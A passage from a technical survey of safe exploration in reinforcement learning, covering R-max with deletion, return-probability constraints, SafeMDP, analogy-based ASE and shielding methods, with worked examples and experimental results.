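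A large enough penalty for falling would reverse this. Walking beats jumping if the penalty is more than 34, and the detour on foot beats the shortcut if the penalty is more than 20. But the right penalty depends on probabilities the agent has yet to learn. If a jump failed once in a billion tries, the penalty would have to be about two billion. The confidence intervals also widen in proportion to the range of possible returns, so the number of tries needed grows with the square of that range. Widening the range from 10 to 44 multiplies the number of tries by about 19.

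The two rules also need different evidence. One observed violation rules out a pair permanently, as long as the environment doesn't change, whereas eliminating an action for low reward takes many tries, and the agent may still have to reverse it. If the agent eliminates walking in s4 because jumping earns more, then falls and deletes the jump, s4 has no action left, even though walking is safe. An agent that uses both rules therefore has to restore the actions it eliminated for low reward whenever it deletes the action that earned more.

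### R-max with deletion

R-max has no deletion step, but one is easy to add. When a state-action pair leads to a violation, the agent deletes it immediately, even if the pair is not yet known. When a state has no actions left, the agent also deletes every pair it has seen lead there, and repeats this for earlier states using the counter method. If the agent enters a state with no actions left, it deletes the pair that led there and the run stops.

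To keep the trace short, suppose the agent knows from the start where "shortcut", "on" and "detour" lead, and what reward each action earns on reaching G. It assumes that an untested action with a reward always reaches G, and it values "back" at 10, the maximum, until it has tried that action m = 29 times. It breaks ties in the order of the table that defines the example. The optimistic agent then goes to s3 first, because it estimates a value of 10 for s3 and at most 6 for s4.

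| What the agent does | How this stage ends | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut, on, left | a fall, on average in the 5th run | left |
| shortcut, on, right | a fall, on average in the 2nd run | right, then on |
| shortcut, back, repeatedly | arrival in s3, where the run stops | back, then shortcut |
| detour, jump | a fall, on average in the 20th run | jump |
| detour, walk | it doesn't end | none |

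The agent ends with the same two pairs as with the known model. In the 4.7% of cases where "back" never leads to s3 in its 29 tries, two unsafe pairs stay in the model. Even then, the agent chooses the detour, because moving back and forth between s1 and s2 earns nothing.

The earn-or-learn argument still holds after this change. The agent deletes a state-action pair only after seeing it lead to a violation or to a state where every action has proved unsafe, so it never deletes a safe pair. Every safe policy thus stays available, and the optimistic model never undervalues it. At any point, the agent either earns nearly as much as the best safe policy or has a fair chance of learning something. It may earn more than that policy while it still uses actions it hasn't found to be unsafe. The agent must replan after each deletion, which takes computing time.

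### At most one violation per directly unsafe pair

Every violation happens on a directly unsafe pair, which the agent immediately deletes and can never take again. Each such pair therefore causes at most one violation. The example has three such pairs, so the agent commits at most three violations, however long it runs. Plain R-max would settle on going left and fall about 200 times in 1,000 runs.

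This bound holds for any m, any transition probabilities and any way of exploring, provided the agent can stop the run in s3 once both actions there are gone. A tightrope walker who has lost balance, for example, cannot stop. If the agent must act anyway, it can fall a fourth time when "back" first takes it to s3. In general, when the agent cannot stop, every run that ends in a violation still deletes at least one pair that was available before, so the total number of violations cannot exceed the number of unsafe pairs, direct and indirect.

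A limit of three falls is useful if falls do little harm, as in a simulator or with a small robot that can get up again. It also satisfies a hard cap of three or more falls. It gives no protection when a single violation is unacceptable, because it permits the first one, and optimism makes it happen early. The agent's first run ends in a fall with probability 0.2, and its first five runs include at least one fall with probability 0.67. If the agent runs forever, all three falls happen with probability one, since it keeps using each unsafe pair until that pair fails.

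The count also grows with the size of the model. The two-car driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues has about 1.1 million states. If only one state in a hundred had a single directly unsafe pair, the bound would allow more than 11,000 crashes. The bound can't be used to predict when the last violation will come. If a jump failed once in a million tries, the agent would jump a million times on average before it fell. The agent's expected exposure, the average number of times it takes unsafe pairs, therefore requires a separate analysis.

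Better exploration alone cannot guarantee that an agent avoids the first violation. For example, two worlds could differ only in which of two untried actions in a state is harmless and which is always fatal. An agent without prior knowledge chooses the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them its first try is fatal with probability at least one half. An agent that must avoid even the first violation therefore needs information before it acts, and it must limit its optimism to state-action pairs that it can certify as safe from this information.

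## Exploring without a first violation (2008 to 2021)

### What the agent needs to know first

Researchers call the choice between two untried actions, one wonderful and one ruinous, the "Heaven or Hell problem". Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, sort methods for safe exploration by the extra assumption each one makes to get around it. Designers can supply four kinds of information:

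- a known safety rule, which lets the agent rule out harmful actions before it acts
- an initial safe set of state-action pairs that the agent can use forever without harm
- a measure of similarity, so that trying one pair tells the agent something about another
- a mentor who chooses for the agent when it asks

An initial safe set protects the agent but gives it no information about the state-action pairs outside the set. In the running example, an agent whose safe set starts with the detour and walking could repeat them forever without learning anything about the jump. The agent can learn about an outside pair from similar pairs, but only if it can safely try one that is similar enough.

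Liaw and Plaut prove this limit for an agent that, in each round, either abstains and earns 0 or commits to a ready-made policy. Committing earns a positive reward in a familiar situation, and that reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose the agent faces T rounds, all at distance T from the familiar situation. If committing earns 1 every time, an agent that always abstains misses a total reward of T. If committing earns 1 − LT, doing it once loses LT − 1. Abstaining doesn't reveal which case applies, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

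A mentor can help the agent across such gaps. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The paper also gives an algorithm that can safely ask less and less often, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states and gradually becomes self-sufficient, even though some errors would be irreparable.

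The agent must also retain what it learns under supervision. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports an experiment with the video game Pong in which a human overseer initially blocked every catastrophic action. After the blocking stopped, the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, despite a penalty for each one. The rate reached zero only when the experimenters switched off learning and made the agent's choices deterministic. By contrast, an agent cannot choose a pruned state-action pair, even while it continues to learn.

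### A backup policy for a gas turbine

Many industrial plants already have a controller that runs them safely, if not very well. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) uses such a controller as a backup policy, which leads the plant back to a known safe area. Before trying an action, the agent estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took that action and then switched to the backup policy. It tries only actions for which this estimate is high enough, and explores outwards from its starting state.

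Their simulated gas turbine shows why the current reward is a poor guide to safety. More fuel gives more power, but above a fuel level of 0.5 a damaging vibration, called humming, grows at every step. The agent can lower the fuel level by only 0.05 per step. With fuel at its maximum of 0.95 and humming at 0.5, the reward is about 3.6, and damage begins only when the reward falls below −1. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming grows almost eighteenfold and pushes the reward below −1.

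In two experiments, the agent explored large parts of the safe area without causing damage. The policies that Hans and colleagues computed from its data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, against an optimum of 1.166. But the method has no safety guarantee, because the agent extrapolates its estimates from limited data. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) objects that the method uses the best estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

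### Safety as the ability to return

Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. As Moldovan and Abbeel point out, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot. They call an exploration policy safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, can still get home with at least a chosen probability c:

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ c.

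This probability also reflects the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each MDP it might be in, and the agent needs a single return policy that works well enough across all of them.

In the running example, let s1 be home, and count reaching G as getting home because the next run starts in s1. From s2, the agent can go back and, if it lands in s3, go left, which gets it home with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. A policy that takes the shortcut once and turns back therefore meets a requirement of 0.98. If the agent keeps moving between s1 and s2, it eventually lands in s3, and its chance of getting home drops to 0.8. So whether the shortcut is acceptable depends on how often the agent takes it. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that pruning pairs cannot express their requirement.

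They also reject two simpler definitions. One requires only that a way home exists in every possible environment. The agent may still not know which way to take if the way home leads through one state in half of the environments and through another in the rest. The other uses average transition probabilities. Suppose a climb either always works or never works, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each attempt works half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out, when in reality there is a 50% chance that it is stuck forever.

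Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula as the agent's route home. Each clause, such as "A or B or not C", becomes a row of three states, and the agent must pass through one state in every row. It can leave a state only if the matching statement is true. The agent considers all combinations of truth values equally likely, so it has a chance of getting home if and only if some combination makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

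The proof uses the same unknown fact in several places, which links them. Planning would be easier without these links, but the agent needs them to learn about a place before going there.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace their requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check. The agent plans with the average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty each time it uses a pair. If P(s′) is the uncertain probability of next state s′ and p̄(s′) is its average, the penalty is

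Σ E[max(0, p̄(s′) − P(s′))], summed over all next states s′.

For a move that either always works or never works, and works with probability q according to the belief, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). It is 0.5 when the odds are even and zero once the agent knows the answer. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the penalized chance of getting home never exceeds the true one. The algorithm repeats three steps:

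1. Find the return policy with the highest penalized chance of getting home.
2. Find the most informative exploration policy that keeps this chance at c or above.
3. Take one action, update the belief and start again.

Linear programming solves both planning problems efficiently. But the penalty can be larger than necessary, so the agent may reject safe policies. In the terrain experiments, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

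Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method with a simulated rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. They measured exploration by how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
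|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Under the strictest requirement in the table, it still learned more than twice as much, so the requirement improved exploration as well as safety. A rover that planned with average probabilities and no penalty did as badly as the unrestricted one, although its nominal requirement was 0.98. A requirement of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

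The guarantee applies separately each time the agent plans, so it does not bound the total risk over a run. Roderick and colleagues add that the agent must know in advance how visible features, such as height, determine where each move leads.

### Predicting safety from nearby measurements

Solving a large planning problem after every step is slow. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reduces the work by checking separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can return from it. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, which the agent knows in advance. The agent must avoid states whose safety value r(s) is below a threshold h. It doesn't know these values in advance and can take noisy measurements of them only in the states it visits.

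To predict the value elsewhere, the agent uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that treats values at nearby points as related. From the measurements so far, it computes a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state. These give the interval

μ(s) ± √β × σ(s),

where β sets how cautious the agent is. The agent keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far, and l(s) is the lowest of them. If r changes by at most L per unit of distance, a new state s is safe whenever some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

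l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two.

The agent may still be unable to reach a state that passes this test, or unable to return from it. SafeMDP checks for both problems with two operators, each starting from the current safe set. The reachability operator adds every state that is one action away. The returnability operator adds states that passed the test and have an action leading into the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. A new state must pass the test and appear in both results.

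The returnability operator starts from home and works outwards, so it never adds a loop with no way home, whereas pruning a known model keeps such a loop if it is harmless.

To choose its next measurement, the agent considers only safe states where a favourable result could prove another state safe. It picks the one with the widest interval, goes there by the shortest safe path and takes the measurement. It stops when all these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

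Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the whole run. It also finds every state that any algorithm could safely prove safe with measurements of accuracy ε. For this guarantee, β after t measurements must be

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular the safety value can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide about it.

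They tested SafeMDP on a map of the same part of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the agent used a safety limit of 25. In 525 rounds, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without the returnability check, it soon got stuck. When the agent ignored the slope limit or chose its actions at random, it eventually attempted an unsafe climb. An agent that kept both safety checks but measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

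The experiment did not use the settings that the theorem requires. With 525 measurements and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would give intervals of more than 480 standard deviations on each side, even if γ were only 1. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives about 1.4. A normally distributed value falls below such an interval about 8% of the time. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration. The result shows that SafeMDP can work on real terrain data with well-chosen settings, but the absence of unsafe actions doesn't follow from the theorem.

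SafeMDP requires knowledge of where each action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops this requirement but still assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with a known limit on how fast the results can change. Each observed move therefore narrows down where an untried one could lead. The agent takes an untried action only if every remaining possible result lies in the safe set. Safety is then certain, not just probable, provided the assumed limit is not too low.

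### Learning from analogous pairs

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, works when transitions are unknown and stochastic. The designer supplies an initial safe set and a list of analogies between state-action pairs. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a low rope before crossing a high one. If both ropes respond in the same way, each step on the low rope is also evidence about the high one.

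For two pairs (s, a) and (u, b), the designer specifies which next states correspond to each other and how much the transition probabilities can differ. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and α(s′) for the state that corresponds to s′ after the other pair. The designer supplies a number Δ such that

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(u, b, α(s′))| ≤ Δ, summed over all next states s′.

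The agent builds confidence sets around its observed frequencies, as Strehl and Littman's method does. If it has tried (u, b) often, it can use the frequencies observed for (u, b) for (s, a) too, as long as it increases the permitted distance by Δ.

ASE also relies on a known minimum transition probability p. Once the permitted distance for a state-action pair is below p/2, the agent can tell exactly which next states are possible, even if it has never tried that pair, because every real transition has probability at least p.

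To expand its safe set, the agent collects all pairs whose possible next states it knows in this way, apart from those it already knows to be directly dangerous. It then removes:

1. pairs it cannot reach from the current safe set
2. pairs from which it has no chance of returning
3. pairs that might lead to a state with no remaining safe action

It repeats these removals until nothing changes and adds the surviving pairs to the safe set, so the resulting set is always closed. The second check requires only a positive chance of return, because an agent that can never leave the set and always has some chance of getting back will eventually get back with probability one.

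### Three policies

Expanding the safe set in every direction would waste time. ASE instead uses an optimistic plan to decide what is worth investigating, and switches between three policies:

- The goal policy pursues the most reward under optimistic assumptions. The agent follows it only if every pair that the plan might use is already in the safe set.
- The exploration policy stays inside the safe set and gathers evidence about pairs that the goal policy would like to use.
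- The switching policy takes the agent back to the route of the goal policy once that route is safe.

To decide what to explore, the agent looks at the state-action pairs where the optimistic plan would leave the safe set. If it knows too little about such a pair, it practises on an analogous pair inside the safe set. If it already knows the pair's possible next states, it looks at the actions available in those states and continues outwards in the same way, because it must also establish a way back. If it finds nothing useful to practise on, it marks the pair as unsafe and makes a new plan.

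Suppose the running example also has a practice ledge that the agent can safely visit from s1. A practice jump has the same probabilities as the jump in s4, but a fall ends on a mat. The ledge, the landing spot and the mat bring the example to nine states. The initial safe set contains the detour, walking in s4 and everything on the practice course, and p is 0.05.

The optimistic plan first takes the shortcut. No safe pair is analogous to it, so the agent marks the shortcut as unsafe without trying it. The next plan takes the detour and jumps, and the agent can practise jumping. The practice jumps show that the real jump could end in F, so the agent settles on walking and never falls in s4.

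With an error of 0.05 for each confidence set, the optimistic planner can still treat the jump as safe, despite the falls, for about 1,850 practice jumps. If the jump were safe, proving it would take nearly 30,000 practice jumps, though 59 are enough to detect a possible fall. ASE needs so many because it estimates the whole distribution before it uses the list of possible next states.

### Five assumptions

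Roderick and colleagues make five assumptions and explain why a guarantee of both safety and near-optimal reward needs them.

The agent starts with a safe set in which it can get from any state to any other. Without a safe set, it would have no first action that it knew to be safe. If it could get stuck in one part of the set, it might never reach the pairs it needs to practise on.

All pairs from which a safe return is possible must also be safely reachable from the start. This excludes "safe islands", where the agent can stay safe but cannot get back. If an island has a safe exit that the agent has not yet established as safe, the agent might stay there forever and miss a large reward elsewhere. If the island has no exit, entering it could still be the best choice, but finding out would require checking every possible way back. ASE is therefore compared only with policies that keep a return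 path open, and it may miss a better one-way route.

ASE assumes that travel within a safe set does not take too long. An ordinary agent can try a state-action pair when it gets there, but ASE may have to travel elsewhere to learn about the pair and then come back. The assumption fails for a random walk that is more likely to move backwards than forwards, because the time to cover a line of n positions is then exponential in n. Roderick and colleagues say it also fails when the two moves are equally likely, but such a walk covers a finite line in about n² steps.

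The fourth assumption is that the minimum transition probability is known. The last is that whenever a returnable pair lies at the edge of the current safe set, there is a safe path back on which every new pair has an analogue inside the set, with Δ at most p/4. For example, a tightrope walker needs to practise turning round as well as walking forward. The assumption about return paths has to hold at every stage of the expansion, because otherwise the agent might stop before it reaches the best safe policy.

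### What the theorem guarantees

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps at which it is more than ε worse than the best returnable safe policy is also limited. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, the limit is of order

H × m × S × A × ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where H is a planning horizon that also depends on travel times within the safe set, and m is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating a pair.

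The agent updates each state-action pair at most m times, so only finitely many confidence sets could be wrong, however long the run. The agent divides the permitted error probability among them. If they are all correct, every expansion produces another closed safe set, and all three policies stay inside it.

The limit on the number of poor steps follows from the same argument as for R-max, that the agent either earns near-optimal reward or learns about its environment, except that here it may first have to travel to a state where it can learn.

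The numbers are far too large to be practical. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is at least about 690 and m exceeds 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors. Roderick and colleagues say that they did not aim for a tight bound and that it doesn't reflect the benefit of their guided exploration, which they use experiments to show.

### Islands in a grid and a platform game

Their grid world has a central island of 7 by 7 cells and four islands of 5 by 5 cells around it. A one-cell-wide strip of dangerous cells separates the islands. The agent can move one cell or jump two, but it slips to one side 60% of the time. It starts on the central island and has to reach a goal on another island. Its initial safe set consists of the central island, except the corners, and all actions there that cannot take it off the island.

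The platform game has three islands with gaps between them. The first island has sand, ice and concrete, and the other two are entirely concrete. A jump always reaches full speed from concrete, half the time from ice and never from sand. To cross a gap, the agent has to jump from concrete. A badly chosen jump can make a fall unavoidable well before the agent lands.

Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE (Strehl and Littman's interval estimation), R-max and epsilon-greedy, which usually follows its current best policy but sometimes acts at random. They also tested versions of R-max and epsilon-greedy that could use only state-action pairs in the certified safe set, and a version of ASE that expanded this set in all directions.

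| Agent | Unsafe states met in the grid world | Unsafe states met in the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other restricted agents | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the unrestricted agents are averages. MBIE entered far fewer unsafe states than R-max because it explored mainly where it expected reward, but its optimism still led it into some. Among the safe agents, ASE took by far the fewest steps that were noticeably worse than the best safe policy.

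### How much the analogies contribute

All agents in these experiments had the analogies, and the unrestricted ones also received large penalties for danger, but some agents still reached unsafe states. Allowing the agent to use only certified pairs prevented violations, and this rule worked for R-max and epsilon-greedy as well as for ASE.

Without analogies, the initial safe set would still have kept the agents safe, but they could never have left the first island. An agent has no records for state-action pairs outside its safe set, so it needs an analogy to certify one as safe.

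The analogies supplied to the agent were very informative. The grid world's five islands have 149 cells, and with eight actions there are 1,192 state-action pairs. The designers specified that an action has exactly the same effect in any two cells within five steps of each other, so the agent effectively had to learn only eight distributions, one for each action, and could do so in the middle of its starting island. In the platform game, they specified that an action works identically anywhere on the same type of surface. The agent still had to learn how well it could jump from each type of surface, but it did not have to learn which features of its situation mattered.

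A false analogy would break the guarantee. Suppose the practice ledge had a better grip, so that practice jumps never failed, but the designer still declared them identical to the jump in s4. After enough practice, ASE would certify the real jump as safe, and the agent would fall once in every twenty attempts. More practice would only add evidence for the wrong answer. The permitted error δ covers only unlucky samples, on the assumption that the analogies are correct.

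ASE does not test whether an analogy is correct. The agent could compare two pairs if both were already in its safe set, but it cannot check the pair it is trying to certify without taking the risk. The experiments used only exact analogies, so they don't show how ASE performs when an analogy is wrong. Even a small error can lead ASE to certify an unsafe pair. In the example, the practice ledge lacks only one outcome, which has a probability of 5%. With a minimum transition probability of 0.001, the designer would have to rule out differences as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

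Leaving out a correct analogy is less serious. The agent might mark a safe pair as unsafe and receive less reward, as it would if the shortcut in the example were harmless, but it would not take an unsafe action as a result. The same is true if the designer sets Δ higher than necessary. A designer who doubts an analogy can therefore omit it or allow for a larger difference, though the agent then needs more practice or receives less reward.

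## Shields built from a given safety model (2015 to 2025)

The agents in the last section had to find out where their actions lead. Engineers often already know this for the part of the environment that affects safety. A warehouse operator, for example, knows the floor plan and roughly how the forklifts move, but not which route is best. An agent given this knowledge as a model only has to learn about rewards.

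If no violation is acceptable, the fixed point of the safety game determines which state-action pairs to delete. Deciding what to delete is harder when the agent may take some risk.

### Permissive strategies

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room without bumping into a janitor who moves at random. The designers know all the transition probabilities, but the robot has to drive on each type of floor to learn how much fuel it uses there. Before the robot starts, a solver computes a permissive strategy, which lists the allowed actions in each state. The strategy is safe if every policy that follows it keeps the probability of a safety violation at or below a threshold λ.

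Such a list is hard to find because actions can be safe separately but not together. In one example from the paper, the threshold is 0.3 and two states each offer a risky action. A policy that takes both has a violation probability of 0.36, while a policy that takes only one stays within the threshold. The list has to leave out one of the two, and either choice excludes some safe policies. Recording every forbidden combination isn't practical either. In a chain of 20 decisions like those in the paper's proof, any ten of the riskier actions together exceed the threshold, so there are 184,756 minimal forbidden combinations.

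The solver therefore looks for one good list. It decides which pairs to keep and picks a number v(s) for each state, which bounds the violation probability from there. Its choices must satisfy four conditions:

- v(start) ≤ λ.
- Every state keeps at least one action.
- v(s) = 1 if s is a violation.
- If the list keeps action a in state s, then v(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

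Suppose λ is 0.05 in the running example. If the list included both the shortcut and "back", the last condition would require v(s1) ≥ v(s2) ≥ 0.9 v(s1) + 0.1 × 0.2, so v(s1) ≥ 0.2. Replacing "back" with "on" gives the same bound. Because 0.2 exceeds λ, the list must exclude the shortcut, but it can include the jump.

The robot then explores with Q-learning, using only the actions on the list, and records their costs. If the best policy it finds still costs too much, the solver excludes that policy and computes another list. The search can stop when the cost is low enough, or when it equals the lowest cost possible without any safety requirement, since no safe policy could do better.

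On a janitor problem with 625 states, the first list contained the best safe policy, which had a cost of 88.6. The program could not confirm that this policy was the best because its lower bound on the cost stayed at 84. The bound was much looser in another problem, where an explorer has to stay in contact with its controller. It was 0.42, while the true optimum was 72.9, because the lowest-cost policy without a safety requirement is never to communicate.

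Junges and colleagues also found that a longer list of allowed actions isn't always more useful. A solver that maximizes the number of allowed actions often makes part of the environment unreachable, because it can then allow every action there. In the running example, deleting only the shortcut keeps seven of the eight pairs, but the agent can never reach four of them.

### Rules about sequences of events

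Alshiekh and colleagues still allowed no violations, but their safety rules could be more complicated. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

Whether the agent may close the valve depends on both the water level and how recently the agent changed the valve's setting. A safety automaton keeps track of that timing in its state. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads each action and observation and enters an error state when the sequence breaks a rule.

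A second automaton models the water flow, with up to 1 litre per second flowing out and between 1 and 2 litres per second flowing in while the valve is open. Combining the two automata gives a safety game with 602 states. The shield allows the actions that keep the agent in the game's winning states, however the water flows within these limits.

The finished shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach its limit of 100.

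The guarantee depends on the second automaton. If the water does something that this automaton rules out, the game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", where the agent has already won and the shield no longer needs to block anything. Alshiekh and colleagues chose this rule because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model, but this means protection can end just when something unexpected happens.

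### Filtering before the choice or correcting afterwards

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent is in effect learning in a smaller MDP without the unsafe state-action pairs.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action first and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent needs no information about the shield, and the method also works for a finished policy that can no longer learn. If the agent is still learning, the designer can have it record either a penalty for the unsafe action or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may keep choosing the unsafe action forever, since the shield always replaces it. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield.

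The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for all the rejected actions at the same time.

Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. For this to hold, the agent must have access to the shield's state if the shield's decisions depend on the past. The shield must also use a fixed rule to choose a replacement when the agent proposes no safe action.

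Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings, and the computation times they report are all 2 seconds or less. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for corrected actions found the best path. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or were penalized for corrections, settled on a worse path. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the score. In the water tank setting, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

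### Comparing risks instead of forbidding them

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, point out that perfect safety is often unattainable. Their shield compares the risks of the available actions. Let rₖ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps that any policy can achieve from state s, so that 1 − rₖ(s) is the highest achievable probability of staying safe. In a violation state, rₖ is always 1. Everywhere else r₀ is 0, and for larger k

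Rₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) rₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′,

rₖ(s) = the smallest Rₖ(s, a) among the actions available in s.

Rₖ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. For the running example, it has these values:

| Pair | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut in s1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| detour in s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
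| on in s2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| back in s2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| left in s3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| right in s3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| walk in s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| jump in s4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With a horizon of one step, the action "on" looks harmless, although it leads to the dead-end state s3. Jansen and colleagues still limit the horizon, to 10 steps in their experiments, because over unlimited time a violation is often certain whatever the agent does, and errors in the model add up. A short horizon also keeps the computation manageable.

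The shield allows an action if

δ × Rₖ(s, a) ≤ rₖ(s),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. Because the threshold is relative to the safest action, the agent always has at least one action left.

In the example, the relative threshold has the odd effect of making the shield strictest where a perfectly safe action exists and more lenient where none does. In s1 and s4, the lowest risk is zero, so for any positive δ the shield blocks every action with any risk, just as pruning does. In s3, where both actions are dangerous, δ = 0.4 allows the agent to go right, which fails half the time.

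### Pac-Man and a warehouse

To keep the model small, Jansen and colleagues leave out everything that affects only the reward. In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results. They estimate the ghosts' transition probabilities by counting the ghosts' moves in smaller mazes.

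These are the averages over 300 training games:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the ghosts still caught the player in about one in six games in the easiest maze and in every game in the hardest. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

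In a simulated warehouse, the agent drove a forklift among other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more states made little difference. A designer can therefore avoid much of the computation by shielding only the few places where accidents tend to start.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ whenever the agent stops making progress, and restoring it afterwards. This can free an agent that the shield has trapped, but the agent may then take more risk because its reward is too low.

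### Computing the shield during the run

A single run never reaches most of the states in a large model, so Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute risks only for the agent's next decision. A robot driving down a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until the next crossing. In the meantime, the program builds a small model of everything that could happen up to that crossing and for a fixed number of steps after it, including every move other agents might make. It then calculates the risk of each way the robot could turn. If another agent commits to a route before the robot arrives, the program can recalculate with less uncertainty.

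They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake has to collect apples without hitting itself or the other snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest computation took about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds.

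The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the answer is late. It is also unsuitable for agents that decide at every step, because the program then has almost no time to compute and must consider far more possible futures.

Könighofer and colleagues use either the relative threshold or a fixed limit on the risk of each action. If every action exceeds the fixed limit, the shield allows only the safest one.

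### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the shield in the running example allows at most 5% risk per decision, calculated over unlimited time. The shortcut and "back" each have a risk of 2%, so the shield allows both. But the risk is 2% only if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, taking the detour once it is back in s1. The agent can instead take the shortcut again, and the shield will allow it again.

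Each loop from s1 to s2 and back has a 10% chance of ending in s3. No action there is within the limit, so the shield allows only left, which fails 20% of the time. After n loops, the probability of a violation is

0.2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The probability of failure is 2% after one loop, 3.8% after two and 5.4% after three. An agent that keeps looping eventually lands in s3 and fails with probability 20%, four times the limit, even though the shield allowed every decision.

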